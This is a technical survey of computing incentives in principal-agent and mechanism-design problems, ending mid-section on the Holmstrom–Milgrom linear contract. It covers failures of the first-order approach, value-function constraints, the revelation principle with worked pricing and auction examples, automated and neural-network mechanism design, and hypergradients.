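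Renner (2020), in *An augmented first-order approach for incentive problems*, ran a standard solver on the relaxed problem, with y limited to the range from −2 to 2. It stopped at x = 1.991 and y = 0.895. At that x, the first-order condition has these solutions:

| y | What it is for the agent | Agent's payoff | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.980 | Highest peak | 2.01 | 3.92 |
| 0.36 | Valley | 0.98 | 0.41 |
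| 0.895 | Lower peak | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The designer's predicted loss at the solver's solution is 0.01. But the agent can nearly double its payoff by moving to −0.980, which raises the designer's loss to 3.92, almost four times the loss at the true optimum.

The same failure occurs in ordinary contract problems. Renner also solves an example by Aloisio Araujo and Humberto Moreira, in which a project succeeds with probability y³. The agent's effort y can be anything from 0 to 0.9 and costs y². Success is worth 5 to the principal and failure is worth 1. The agent's utility from pay is its square root, and the best contract pays nothing for failure. If the payment for success is x, the agent's expected gain is

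> y³√x − y² = y²(y√x − 1).

To induce an effort of 0.9, the principal must make this gain at least zero, which requires a payment of 1/0.81, or about 1.235. The first-order approach instead gives a payment of about 0.549, which makes the agent's marginal payoff zero at 0.9. But at that payment the agent's gain falls steadily from 0 at no effort to −0.27 at an effort of 0.9, so the approach has picked the agent's worst action. The agent does nothing, and the principal gets 1 instead of the expected 3.5 or so. The correct contract brings in about 3.0.

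### Conditions that rule out a second peak

The approach goes wrong in that example because each unit of effort raises the chance of success by more than the last. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, gives two conditions that together rule out such cases:

- The monotone likelihood ratio condition requires the score q′/q to rise with output.
- The convexity of the distribution function condition requires Q(z, y), the probability that output is at most z, to be a convex function of effort for every z.

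Under the first condition, higher output is always better evidence of effort, so the optimal payment never falls as output rises. Together with the first, the second means that effort has diminishing returns: it makes low output less likely, but each further unit of effort reduces the probability by less. To see why this is enough, integrate the agent's expected utility by parts. If z̄ is the highest possible output,

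> U(y) = u(t(z̄)) − ∫ u′(t(z)) t′(z) Q(z, y) dz − c(y).

When pay rises with output, the integral is a sum of convex functions of effort with positive weights, so it is convex too. Subtracting the integral and a convex cost makes the agent's gain concave in effort, so any effort level where the slope is zero is a best response.

Stole points out that a common version of this proof is circular. It takes the sign of μ, and hence the fact that pay rises with output, from a proof by Holmstrom that already assumes the agent is at a maximum. Rogerson avoids this by first requiring only that U′(y) be at least zero. The multiplier on an inequality of this kind cannot be negative, so pay rises with output. Rogerson then shows that U′(y) is exactly zero at the solution. Jewitt's covariance argument also avoids the circularity, but only for a risk-neutral principal.

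The second condition excludes many standard models. Stole notes that if output is effort plus random noise, the condition requires the density of the noise to increase over its whole range, which rules out the bell curve. In *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*, LiCalzi and Spaeter (2003) knew of only one non-trivial distribution in the earlier literature that met both conditions, Q = zʸ for outputs between 0 and 1. They added two large families, which include Q = z + (z − z²)/(1 + y) and some distributions with a single-peaked density. Some plausible distributions therefore satisfy both conditions, but few of those commonly used by statisticians do.

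These conditions are also far from necessary. Holmstrom's repairman example violates the second condition, because with an exponential distribution Q is concave in effort for running times above twice the average, but the first-order approach is still valid there.

Jewitt's 1988 conditions cover the repairman. They rely partly on the agent's attitude to risk:

- The score rises with output, at a diminishing rate.
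- The agent's utility from pay is a concave function of 1/u′.
- Average output rises with effort, at a diminishing rate.
- The area under Q up to any given output falls with effort, at a diminishing rate.

Under the first two conditions, Holmstrom's formula makes the agent's utility from pay a concave function of output. For the repairman, utility is linear in output, which still counts as concave. The other two conditions ensure that the average of any increasing concave function of output is concave in effort, so the agent's gain again has no second peak. Stole lists other cases that Jewitt's conditions cover, including an agent with constant absolute risk aversion and output with a gamma or Poisson distribution.

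The main objection to Jewitt's conditions concerns limited liability. A contract that pays nothing up to some output and then rises, as a stock option does, is not concave. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) adds that Jewitt's conditions can hold when no optimal contract exists, in which case the first-order approach is only vacuously valid. This happens with normally distributed output and logarithmic utility if pay has no floor.

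### Agents with good outside options

Earlier researchers looked for conditions that make the first-order approach valid whatever the agent's reservation utility. Azevedo and Wolff reach a much more favourable conclusion by dropping that requirement. They keep limited liability and prove that, for any given intended action, the approach is valid once the agent's reservation utility is high enough.

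In their main example, the agent has $50,000 of wealth and logarithmic utility, and output is normally distributed around the agent's effort with a standard deviation of $50,000. If w₀ is the agent's wealth and σ the standard deviation, the payment condition with a floor at zero becomes

> t(z) = max(0, λ + μ(z − y)/σ² − w₀).

The agent gets nothing below a threshold and a fixed share of any output above it. When the outside option is worth −$1,000, the threshold is fairly close to the intended output, and the agent does as well by making almost no effort as by making the intended effort. The relaxed problem ignores this alternative, so its solution is wrong. The first-order approach is valid at all the positive reservation wages plotted, which go up to $50,000.

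A better outside option forces the principal to pay more, which lowers the threshold until the agent is almost certain to be paid something. The kink in the contract then has little effect on the agent's decision. The agent's payoff has a single peak because its shape depends mostly on the cost of effort, which is convex.

This result is consistent with the older view that validity conditions are restrictive. The approach fails in the normal–logarithmic example when the outside option is poor, so any condition that guarantees validity for every outside option must exclude that example.

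The theorem shows that a high enough reservation utility exists, but the evidence that ordinary values are high enough comes from computed examples. The theorem also requires a score that rises without limit as output rises. With a fat-tailed Student-t distribution, the score returns towards zero at extreme outputs, because a very high or very low result is probably luck. In the paper's example with this distribution, the first-order approach fails at every reservation wage that leaves the principal a profit.

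### Adding back the inequalities that matter

Where the approach fails, the principal can keep the first-order condition and restore some of the missing inequalities, as Mirrlees proposed. Ke and Ryan call each restored inequality, U(y) ≥ U(ŷ) for one alternative ŷ, a no-jump constraint because it stops the agent from jumping to ŷ.

In Mirrlees's example, the solver's first answer fails because the agent prefers y = −0.980. Requiring y to be at least as good for the agent as −0.980 lowers the designer's best x from 1.991 to about 1.0005. At that x the agent still slightly prefers −0.957, and adding the same requirement for −0.957 lowers x to 1.000 after rounding. Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm for contracts uses the same kind of loop. It solves the relaxed problem, searches for the agent's most profitable deviation, adds the corresponding inequality and repeats until no deviation is profitable.

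Each run took about 3 to 14 milliseconds in their benchmarks, partly because the first round was often enough. The loop can get stuck, so as a fallback they divide actions and outputs into a grid and solve the resulting convex program, an approach similar to Grossman and Hart's. This takes about 230 milliseconds and finds the global optimum for the grid.

Ke and Ryan also use optimisation to choose the alternative action, picking the one that is hardest to deter. They show that a single no-jump constraint is enough under a monotone likelihood ratio and some further conditions.

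### The value function as a constraint

Jiří Outrata suggested in 1990 that the designer could impose all the inequalities at once through the value-function constraint, f(x, y) ≥ V(x). At the solver's false solution to Mirrlees's example, f is 1.04 and V is 2.01, so this constraint rules it out.

The first of two practical difficulties is that V rarely has a formula. Renner computes it at a sample of values of x, which is usually easy because the agent's problem is simple once x is fixed, and interpolates between the results. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many numbers the designer chooses, so a contract with many separate payments requires a lot of it.

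The other difficulty is that the usual optimality conditions break down. Solvers look for multipliers that balance the slope of the objective against the slopes of the constraints, and a constraint qualification is a condition which guarantees that such multipliers exist. But f(x, y) − V(x) is never positive, and it equals zero exactly at the agent's best responses. Every permitted point is therefore a maximum of f − V, where its slope is zero if V is smooth. In the worker example,

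> f(x, y) − V(x) = xy − y²/2 − x²/2 = −(x − y)²/2.

At the optimum, x = y = 1/2, the employer's profit (1 − x)y has a slope of −1/2 in x and 1/2 in y. The constraint has zero slope in both, so no multiplier on it can balance the slopes of the profit. Bai and colleagues credit Jane Ye and Daoli Zhu with showing that the standard constraint qualification fails for every value-function reformulation, including those where V has kinks.

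Ye and Zhu's remedy is to keep the agent's first-order condition and turn the value-function constraint into a penalty:

> maximise F(x, y) + ξ(f(x, y) − V(x)), subject to the agent's first-order condition,

where ξ is a positive weight. Each part needs the other. In the worker example, the penalty alone with a weight of 10 gives x = 0.474 and y = 0.526, and the error disappears only as the weight grows without limit. Adding the first-order condition y = x makes the answer exactly 1/2 at any weight. In Mirrlees's example, the first-order condition alone lets x drift up towards 2. Just beyond x = 1, each unit of x cuts the designer's loss by about 2 but opens a gap of about 0.98 between V and f. Any weight above about 2.04 therefore keeps x at 1.

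Ye and Zhu use the term "partial calmness" for the property that some finite weight is enough. This property can fail, but Bai and colleagues cite a proof that it holds in nearly all problems of this combined form when the designer chooses a single number.

Renner's solver, with V interpolated from 315 points, finds x = 0.9985 and y = 0.9576 in Mirrlees's example. In the project example, with 258 points, it finds a payment of 1.237, while the exact value is 1.235. At both solutions the agent strictly prefers the intended action, so the designer doesn't depend on how the agent breaks a tie.

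### Polynomial and directional methods

Philipp Renner and Karl Schmedders used an algebraic method in 2015. If f is a polynomial in the agent's choice, one can prove that y is a best response by writing the difference f(x, y) − f(x, ŷ) as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. In the worker example, the difference at y = x is (ŷ − x)²/2, which is a square.

These methods can guarantee a global optimum. But, as Renner explains, they require the agent's payoff to be a polynomial or a ratio of polynomials, which rules out many popular models. The size of the problem also grows exponentially with the number of choices the agent makes, while the computation needed for the value-function method grows with the number of choices the designer makes. When Azevedo and Wolff ran Renner and Schmedders's program on an executive-pay example in which the contract could combine only a fixed payment,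 shares and options, it took about 100 seconds.

The directional approach of Bai and colleagues makes the first-order condition valid on one side of a tie. In Mirrlees's example, the curve of zero marginal payoff and the agent's true responses coincide for x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding these two limits to the first-order condition gives the true optimum, at x = 1.

To find the correct side in general, Bai and colleagues compare how the agent's payoff from each tied response changes with x. When x falls slightly below 1, the payoff at −0.957 falls by about 0.998 per unit of x and the payoff at 0.957 falls by about 0.022, so the agent prefers 0.957. The method also requires that no other stationary point be close to the intended response.

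Bai and colleagues apply this to hidden-action problems in which effort shifts probability from one fixed output distribution to another. Unlike earlier results for this model, theirs do not require the shift to show diminishing returns to effort. However, their results describe the solution near a given optimum, so the designer still needs another method to find a candidate.

### When the solver's answer is only local

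Even when the agent's payoff has a single peak, using the first-order condition can lead a solver to a wrong answer. If the agent's choice is constrained, the condition includes a multiplier for each constraint, and the solver treats these multipliers as extra variables. Stephan Dempe and Joydeep Dutta warn that a local optimum of this enlarged problem may not be a local optimum of the original one, a warning cited by Renner and by Bai and colleagues.

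For example, suppose an agent wants y to be as large as possible but must keep it at or below both 1 + x and 1 − x. The agent chooses y = 1 − |x|. The designer wants a large x, up to some maximum.

At x = 0 both limits bind, and any two non-negative multipliers that add up to one satisfy the agent's first-order condition. Suppose the solver arrives there with a multiplier of 1 on the first limit and 0 on the second. As long as the first multiplier stays positive, the first limit must bind, so y = 1 + x. The second limit then requires x to be at most zero. No small change can therefore raise x, so the solver reports a local optimum at zero, although the designer could raise x freely in the original problem. To get past zero, the solver would have to switch the multipliers from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in one jump.

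Dempe and Dutta also show that global solutions can differ if no action strictly satisfies all the agent's constraints. Neither problem arises when the agent chooses one number between two fixed bounds, because at most one bound can bind at a time, which makes the multipliers unique.

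## Hidden types: how the revelation principle removes the inner problem

When the agent's type is hidden, the designer can fix the agent's response in advance and doesn't have to work out which choice each contract will bring, as it does when the action is hidden. The revelation principle shows that the designer loses nothing by considering only rules under which the agent reports its type and reporting truthfully is a best response.

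### The principle and its proof

A mechanism is a rule that turns an agent's message into an outcome. The message might be a bid, an offer in a negotiation or a choice from a menu, and the outcome usually includes a payment. Message m leads to outcome g(m), which has value u(g(m), θ) to an agent of type θ. The agent sends the message m*(θ) that maximises this value. In a direct mechanism, the only possible messages are the types themselves.

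For a single agent, the revelation principle is that, for any mechanism g and any best responses m* to it, some direct mechanism gives every type the same outcome as under g and makes truthful reporting a best response.

The proof constructs that direct mechanism. Let the outcome after a reported type θ̂ be

> h(θ̂) = g(m*(θ̂)).

An agent of type θ who tells the truth gets g(m*(θ)), as before. If it reports θ̂ instead, it gets g(m*(θ̂)). It could have obtained that outcome in the original mechanism by sending m*(θ̂), but m*(θ) was at least as good for it. Therefore u(h(θ), θ) ≥ u(h(θ̂), θ) for every θ̂, so the agent gains nothing by lying.

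In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm picture the construction as an interface between the agent and the original mechanism. The agent enters its type, and the interface sends the mechanism whatever message is best for an agent of that type. The agent therefore has no reason to misreport its type.

Suppose a shop sells a coat for 100 this week and 60 next week. Keen customers buy now and the others wait. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the shop asks customers whether they are keen, then sells the coat now for 100 to those who say yes and next week for 60 to those who say no. Nobody gains by lying, because telling the truth gets each customer what they would have chosen anyway.

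The principle changes the bilevel program in a simple way. If P(θ) is the probability of type θ and F is the designer's objective, the program becomes:

> maximise the sum over θ of P(θ)F(h(θ), θ) over h,
> subject to u(h(θ), θ) ≥ u(h(θ̂), θ) for every pair of types θ and θ̂,
> and u(h(θ), θ) ≥ 0 for every θ.

The last line is the participation constraint, with the outside option worth zero. The agent still maximises, but the designer already knows that the truthful report must be optimal, so a list of inequalities can replace the inner problem. With hidden actions, the Grossman–Hart method needed a separate program for each action the principal might want to induce. Here, ten types choosing among ten reports could respond in 10¹⁰ ways, but the revelation principle lets the designer consider only the one in which every type is honest. This requires 90 incentive inequalities and ten participation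 constraints.

The revelation principle relies on the optimistic convention, because truthful reporting only has to be one of the agent's best responses. Ties are common at the optimum, as they were with hidden actions.

### A seller facing two kinds of buyer

Suppose a seller can make a product of any quality q at a cost of q²/2. Half of the buyers value it at 2q and the other half at 3q, and each buys at most one. If the seller could tell them apart, it would raise the quality offered to each buyer until any further increase would cost more than it was worth to that buyer, then charge the buyer's full value. Low-value buyers would get quality 2 for a price of 4, and high-value buyers would get quality 3 for a price of 9. The seller would make a profit of 2 on each low-value buyer and 4.5 on each high-value buyer, or 3.25 on average.

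If the seller can't tell buyers apart, this menu fails. A high-value buyer gains nothing from quality 3 at a price of 9, but gains 6 − 4 = 2 from the cheaper product. Every buyer therefore chooses the cheaper product, and the average profit falls to 2. If the seller cuts the higher price to 7, high-value buyers also gain 2 from quality 3 and so will take it, which raises the average profit to 2.25.

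The seller can do better by changing the low quality as well. Let the menu offer quality q_L at price p_L to buyers who report a low value, and q_H at p_H to those who report a high one. The program is:

> maximise ½(p_L − q_L²/2) + ½(p_H − q_H²/2),
> subject to 3q_H − p_H ≥ 3q_L − p_L (a high-value buyer doesn't gain by reporting a low value),
> 2q_L − p_L ≥ 2q_H − p_H (a low-value buyer doesn't gain by reporting a high value),
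> 2q_L − p_L ≥ 0 and 3q_H − p_H ≥ 0 (both are willing to buy).

The seller can raise p_L until low-value buyers gain nothing, which gives p_L = 2q_L. A high-value buyer who reports a low value then gains 3q_L − 2q_L = q_L. To make the truth at least as good, the seller has to leave high-value buyers a gain of q_L, so p_H = 3q_H − q_L. The other two constraints then hold whenever q_H is at least q_L. Average profit becomes

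> ½(q_L − q_L²/2) + ½(3q_H − q_H²/2),

which is highest at q_L = 1 and q_H = 3. The prices are 2 and 8, and the average profit is 2.5.

| Situation | Low-value buyers get | High-value buyers get | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller knows each buyer's value | Quality 2 for 4 | Quality 3 for 9 | 3.25 |
| Same menu, values hidden | Quality 2 for 4 | Quality 2 for 4 | 2 |
| Higher price cut to 7 | Quality 2 for 4 | Quality 3 for 7 | 2.25 |
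| Best menu, values hidden | Quality 1 for 2 | Quality 3 for 8 | 2.5 |

Economists call the gain of q_L an information rent, because high-value buyers receive it only for knowing something the seller doesn't. The rent rises with the quality offered to low-value buyers, so the seller lowers that quality. Cutting it from 2 to 1 reduces the profit on each low-value buyer from 2 to 1.5, but lets the seller charge high-value buyers 8 instead of 7. The high quality stays at 3, because there are no buyers with a still higher value who might choose it.

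The seller earns 0.75 less on average than if it knew buyers' values. Buyers receive 0.5 of this as rent, and the other 0.25 is lost altogether because low-value buyers get a worse product.

The distortion grows with the proportion of high-value buyers. If that proportion is k, the best quality to offer low-value buyers is 2 − k/(1 − k), as long as this is positive. When one buyer in ten has a high value, it is about 1.89, so there is little distortion. When at least two in three do, the seller offers only quality 3 at a price of 9, and low-value buyers buy nothing.

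### When several agents report

With more than one agent, each agent's best report may depend on the others' reports, so the designer must choose between two versions of incentive compatibility. In a dominant-strategy mechanism, truthful reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report, while in a Bayes–Nash mechanism it only has to be best on average when the others are honest. The same construction proves the revelation principle for both versions.

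In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), Roger Myerson gives an example with one buyer and one seller. The seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and the buyer values it at either $100 or $20. The four combinations are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, proposes a price halfway between the two.

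A seller with a value of $0 who reports it honestly sells at $10 or $50, for an average gain of $30. By claiming a value of $80, the seller loses the sale to a low-value buyer but gets $90 from a high-value one, for an average gain of $45. Splitting the difference is therefore not incentive compatible, even though every worthwhile trade would happen if both sides were honest.

Myerson then looks for the rule that treats the two sides alike, satisfies the incentive constraints and trades as often as possible. When exactly one side is in a weak bargaining position (a seller with a value of $0 or a buyer with a value of $100), they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the weak side a profit of $20. A weak seller then expects to make $33.33 whether honest or lying. The incentive constraints therefore prevent one worthwhile trade in nine.

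### Myerson's optimal auction

Myerson's 1981 paper on auctions applies the same reasoning to a seller with one item and several bidders, whose values are independent draws from known distributions. Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, explain the result through take-it-or-leave-it offers. In a truthful auction, each bidder in effect faces a price that depends only on the other bids, and a bidder who bids above this price wins and pays it. A winner who raises the bid therefore still wins, a property called monotonicity. Once the seller has chosen a monotone rule for who wins, the payments are determined, because a winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

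It remains to choose who wins. Suppose a bidder's value lies between 0 and 1, with density d and cumulative distribution D. An offer at price o brings in o(1 − D(o)) on average. This equals the average of the following quantity over all the values that the bidder might have, counting it as zero for values below o, at which the bidder refuses:

> v(x) = x − (1 − D(x))/d(x).

Myerson called v(x) the virtual valuation of a bidder with value x. The subtracted term reflects information rent. Selling to a bidder with value x means giving a better deal to the fraction 1 − D(x) of bidders with higher values, and the seller weighs this against the number of bidders at x. In the two-buyer example, the same calculation lowers the low-value buyer's worth per unit of quality from 2 to 1, so the best quality to offer that buyer is 1.

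The seller's average revenue therefore equals the average virtual valuation of the winner, counted as zero when the seller keeps the item. The best auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual valuation, or keeps it if all are negative. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, v(x) = 2x − 1, which is positive above 1/2. With two such bidders, the best auction sets a minimum price of 1/2. If the higher bid is at least that much, the higher bidder wins and pays the larger of 1/2 and the other bid. This auction brings in 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 without the minimum price, but the seller keeps the item a quarter of the time, even though both bidders want it.

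If bidders' values are drawn from different ranges, the item may go to someone who values it less. Suppose a second bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so a value of x gives a virtual valuation of 2x − 2. A first bidder with a value of 0.8 then has a virtual valuation of 0.6 and beats a second bidder with a value of 1.2, whose virtual valuation is 0.4. The winner pays 0.7, the value at which the two would tie. Favouring the bidder from the lower range forces the other to bid more.

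This rule is monotone when v rises with x. For other distributions, Myerson flattened the falling stretches of v by a procedure called ironing. Both steps need independent values. If values are correlated, a higher bid also changes what the seller should infer about the other bidders, and a bidder who would have won can lose by bidding more. Guo and colleagues note that even approximating the best deterministic auction is then NP-hard.

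### Honesty and obedience together

Many agents have both a hidden type and a hidden action. An insurer, for instance, doesn't know how risky a driver is or how carefully they drive. Myerson extended the revelation principle to this case in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982). The agent reports its type, and the mechanism then sets the principal's decision and recommends an action to the agent. The principal need only consider mechanisms in which the agent does best by reporting its type honestly and following the recommendation.

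Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write the model as a linear program. Let π(x, a; θ) be the probability that the principal takes decision x and recommends action a after report θ, and let V(x, a; θ) be the agent's payoff. The incentive constraint for true type θ and false report θ̂ is

> Σ π(x, a; θ) V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a; θ̂) max V(x, a′; θ),

where the sums run over x and a, and the maximum is over the actions a′. The right side allows the agent to lie and then disobey. When the lists of decisions and actions are finite, each maximum is a known number, so the constraint is linear in the probabilities.

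A contract that deters lying alone and disobedience alone may not deter a worker from doing both. Suppose effort costs 1. An ordinary worker succeeds half the time with effort and never without it, while an able worker succeeds three quarters of the time with effort and half the time without. The principal offers ordinary workers a bonus of 2 for success and recommends effort, and offers able workers a bonus of 1 and recommends no effort. An able worker who reports honestly and follows the recommendation gets 0.5 on average. Lying and then making the recommended effort also yields 0.5, and reporting honestly but making an effort loses 0.25. But an able worker who claims to be ordinary and then makes no effort gets the bonus of 2 half the time, for an average of 1. To prevent this, the principal must raise the able worker's bonus to 2 as well.

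### Why the combined contract problem is hard

In Myerson's model the principal chooses from a finite list, whereas a contract's payments can take any value. The revelation principle still fixes the agent's report, but not the action each type should take. For any assignment of actions to types, finding the best menu of contracts is a linear program. With T types and n actions there are nᵀ assignments, so 20 types and three actions give about 3.5 billion.

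No efficient algorithm is likely to avoid this in general. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) proves that finding the best single contract or the best menu is APX-hard, so even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard. The result holds even when the number of actions is a small constant, so the difficulty comes from the number of types.

Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023) show in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* that the principal's profit from the best menu can exceed the profit from the best single contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the larger of the number of actions and the logarithm of the number of types.

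Randomising makes the problem tractable. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022) shows that an almost optimal menu of randomised contracts can be found in time polynomial in the problem's size. Gan and colleagues later found a simpler method that also covers other design problems. Their mechanism responds to a report by randomly drawing an action to recommend, with a contract attached to each action. The resulting program is nonconvex because it contains products of a probability π and a payment x. Replacing each product πx with a single variable z makes the program convex, and dividing z by π recovers the payment.

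The division fails if the solution has π = 0 and z > 0. The principal then wants to make an ever larger payment with an ever smaller probability, so no best menu exists. Gan and colleagues mix in a little of another mechanism that gives the action a positive probability, which brings the principal as close to the best value as desired. But a contract that pays a very large sum on rare occasions may be hard to use in practice, particularly if the agent dislikes risk or doubts that the principal can pay.

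### Mechanism design by linear program

Myerson's auction and the two-buyer menu have formulas because their types lie in a simple order. For problems without this structure, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed automated mechanism design in 2002, in which a computer designs a mechanism for each case. The user lists the possible types with their probabilities, the possible outcomes, and how much each type values each outcome. The variables are the probabilities p(o | θ₁, θ₂) of choosing outcome o after reports θ₁ and θ₂. The designer's objective and the incentive constraints are both linear in these variables, so the best randomised mechanism can be found by solving a linear program.

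One of their examples has three outcomes and no payments. Agent 1 has two equally likely types, and agent 2 has only one.

| Outcome | Worth to agent 1, type A | Worth to agent 1, type B | Worth to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The designer wants to maximise total worth. If the designer knew the types, they would choose outcome 3 for type A and outcome 1 for type B, for an average of 6. But type A would then claim to be type B, because outcome 1 is worth 1 to it and outcome 3 is worth nothing. The best deterministic mechanism gives type A outcome 2, which lowers the average to 5. A randomised mechanism can choose between outcomes 2 and 3 with equal probability when agent 1 reports type A. Reporting honestly is then worth an expected 1 to type A, the same as lying, and the average total rises to 5.5.

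If the mechanism must choose a definite outcome, each probability has to be 0 or 1, and the program is no longer linear. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the deterministic problem without payments is NP-complete, even with two agents and a designer who only wants to maximise total worth. In *Automated mechanism design*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) extend this result to mechanisms with payments when the designer has other objectives. In *Open problem*, a note written in 2015, Conitzer (2026) points out that randomised mechanisms would be unacceptable in many real applications, and asks whether a fast method exists for deterministic mechanisms whose payments must add up to zero.

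*Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* reports early tests in which a standard solver rediscovered Myerson's auction and produced new mechanisms for settling divorce disputes. The main limit is size, since the program needs variables for every combination of types. Ten agents with five types each have almost ten million combinations, before counting outcomes.

### Learned auctions and the return of the inner problem

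Selling several different items is difficult even with few bidders. After Myerson solved the case of one item, nobody found the best auction for two items and two bidders in general. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, therefore trained neural networks, called RegretNet, to map bids to an allocation and payments. The training maximises revenue on sampled values, subject to a limit on each bidder's regret:

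> regret = (highest payoff from any report) − (payoff from the truth), averaged over the sampled values.

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in an auction exactly when every bidder's regret is zero. A trained network only roughly meets this condition, and measuring regret requires finding each bidder's most profitable false report. This brings back the inner maximisation that the revelation principle removed. RegretNet handles it by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each false report in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff. After 25 such steps, the training algorithm updates the network to raise revenue and lower regret, with a growing penalty on any remaining regret.

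On small problems with known solutions, the networks came very close to the best revenue, with a measured regret below 0.001. For two bidders and three items, training took about nine hours. The linear program had about four million constraints and took 69 hours, even with each value rounded to one of five levels. Because of the rounding, its solution had a regret of 0.019 and sometimes charged bidders more than the items were worth to them.

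A weak search for lies misses profitable ones, which lowers these regret figures and makes the auction look more truthful than it is. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three bidders and ten items. RegretFormer, a later network of the same kind, had a measured regret of 0.005 under its own search settings. Under the settings from another network, ALGnet, which take much smaller steps, it had 0.144, about 28 times higher. ALGnet's own measured regret rose from 0.0016 to 0.0047 when the search ran for 2,000 steps instead of 300. For five bidders and ten items, a thorough search took 217 hours and found about 35 times as much regret as a three-hour one.

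The revenue figures for such auctions assume honest bids, so they can be too high if bidders gain by lying. For example, RegretNet reports revenue of 0.554 with one buyer and two items, although the best truthful mechanism earns 0.550.

Some designs avoid the search by using a network that can represent only truthful auctions. For a single buyer, the network can learn a menu of items and prices, and the mechanism gives the buyer whichever option is best according to the reported values. Reporting truthfully is then a best response, because it gets the buyer's favourite option. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that such designs need no inner maximisation during training but restrict the mechanisms that the network can represent.

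Guo and colleagues instead check truthfulness after training. For one item and correlated bidders, they train a very small network to choose the winner. An exact solver then searches for a case where a higher bid would turn a winner into a loser. If it finds none, the threshold payments make the auction exactly truthful. If it finds one, they retrain the network or raise the winner's price to remove the violation. In their main comparison, revenue was on average 0.26 per cent below an upper bound that truthful auctions generally cannot reach. Revenue from the best alternative, a version of RegretNet made exactly truthful in the same way, was 2.7 per cent below the bound.

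Designers can also give up on truthful bidding and predict the bids instead, as Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) do in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*. But the inner problem is then to find an equilibrium among the bidders.

### What the principle needs

The proof assumes that the designer will apply the rule h whatever the report reveals. If the agent expects the designer to renege or renegotiate after learning the type, truthful reporting may no longer be the agent's best choice, as with the producer whose costs were hidden.

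Commitment is even harder when the two sides meet repeatedly and the designer is learning. In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study an agent that may misreport now to get better terms later, a problem related to the ratchet effect in economics. Their algorithm delays using new reports, so an agent that discounts later rewards gains little from misreporting.

Every type must also be able to send every report at no cost. Suppose that all low-value buyers in the example are students, no high-value buyers are, and the seller can ask for a student card. The seller can then sell quality 2 for 4 to card holders and quality 3 for 9 to everyone else, and earn the full 3.25. A direct mechanism based on unsupported claims can't do this, because high-value buyers would claim to be students. The proof fails here because a high-value buyer could not have shown the card in the original mechanism.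 Reports can also be too long to be practical. A bidder with a different value for each combination of 30 items would have to report more than a billion numbers.

When there are several agents, their reports may need to stay confidential. In Myerson's trading example, suppose a seller who values the item at $0 learned that the buyer valued it at $100. The seller would get $50 by reporting honestly, but about $67 on average by claiming a value of $80, because the item would then sell for $80 with probability 5/6.

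Finally, the agent must be able to work out that reporting truthfully is best, or trust someone who says so. This is easiest in a dominant-strategy mechanism, where the agent doesn't have to predict what others will report. It is harder when honesty gains the agent little. Under the best menu in the two-buyer example, high-value buyers gain 1 from either product, so a slight error could lead them to choose the cheaper one.

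The designer also has to know what the outcomes are worth to each type, since the inequalities depend on those numbers. If high-value buyers actually value quality at 2.9 per unit instead of 3, they gain 0.7 from quality 3 at a price of 8, and 0.9 from quality 1 at a price of 2. They all choose the cheaper product, and the seller's profit falls from 2.5 to 1.5. Charging 7.75 instead of 8 would have prevented this, and would have reduced average profit by only 0.125 if the original estimate had been right.

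## Computing incentives by gradient

A designer with thousands of numbers to set, such as the weights of a neural network that runs an auction, can rarely derive a formula for the best choice. The usual method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts every number slightly in the direction that raises the designer's payoff. The gradient has to include how each adjustment affects that payoff by changing the agent's response, and is then called a hypergradient.

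### Deriving the hypergradient

Suppose that the agent's best response y(x) is unique, lies inside the permitted range and changes smoothly with x. The agent's marginal payoff is then zero at every x:

> f_y(x, y(x)) = 0,

where the subscript shows the variable of differentiation. Because this holds for every x, the derivative of the left side with respect to x is also zero:

> f_yx + f_yy · y′(x) = 0, so y′(x) = −f_yx/f_yy.

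The term f_yx is the amount by which a stronger incentive raises the agent's marginal payoff. The term f_yy is negative at a peak and measures how quickly the marginal payoff falls as the agent does more. An agent therefore reacts most when the incentive shifts the marginal payoff a lot and the peak is fairly flat. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

> dF/dx = F_x + F_y · y′(x) = F_x − F_y · f_yx/f_yy.

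F_x is the incentive's direct effect on the designer, with the agent's behaviour held fixed. The rest is the indirect effect, which is the marginal value of y to the designer times the change in y per unit change in the incentive.

For the worker paid a share x of output, f_yx is 1 and f_yy is −1, so effort rises one for one with the share. The employer's profit is (1 − x)y. At a share of 1/4, the direct effect of a higher share is −1/4, because the employer gives away more of the existing output. The indirect effect is 3/4, because the employer keeps three quarters of the extra output. The hypergradient is therefore 1/2, and the employer should raise the share.

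### The linear contract of Holmstrom and Milgrom

Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's 1987 model has become the standard test for such calculations because its solution is a short formula. Output is the agent's effort, a, plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The agent receives a fixed payment plus a share b of output. Effort costs the agent c·a²/2, and the risk in the agent's pay is equivalent to the agent losing r·b²σ²/2 in money, where r measures risk aversion.

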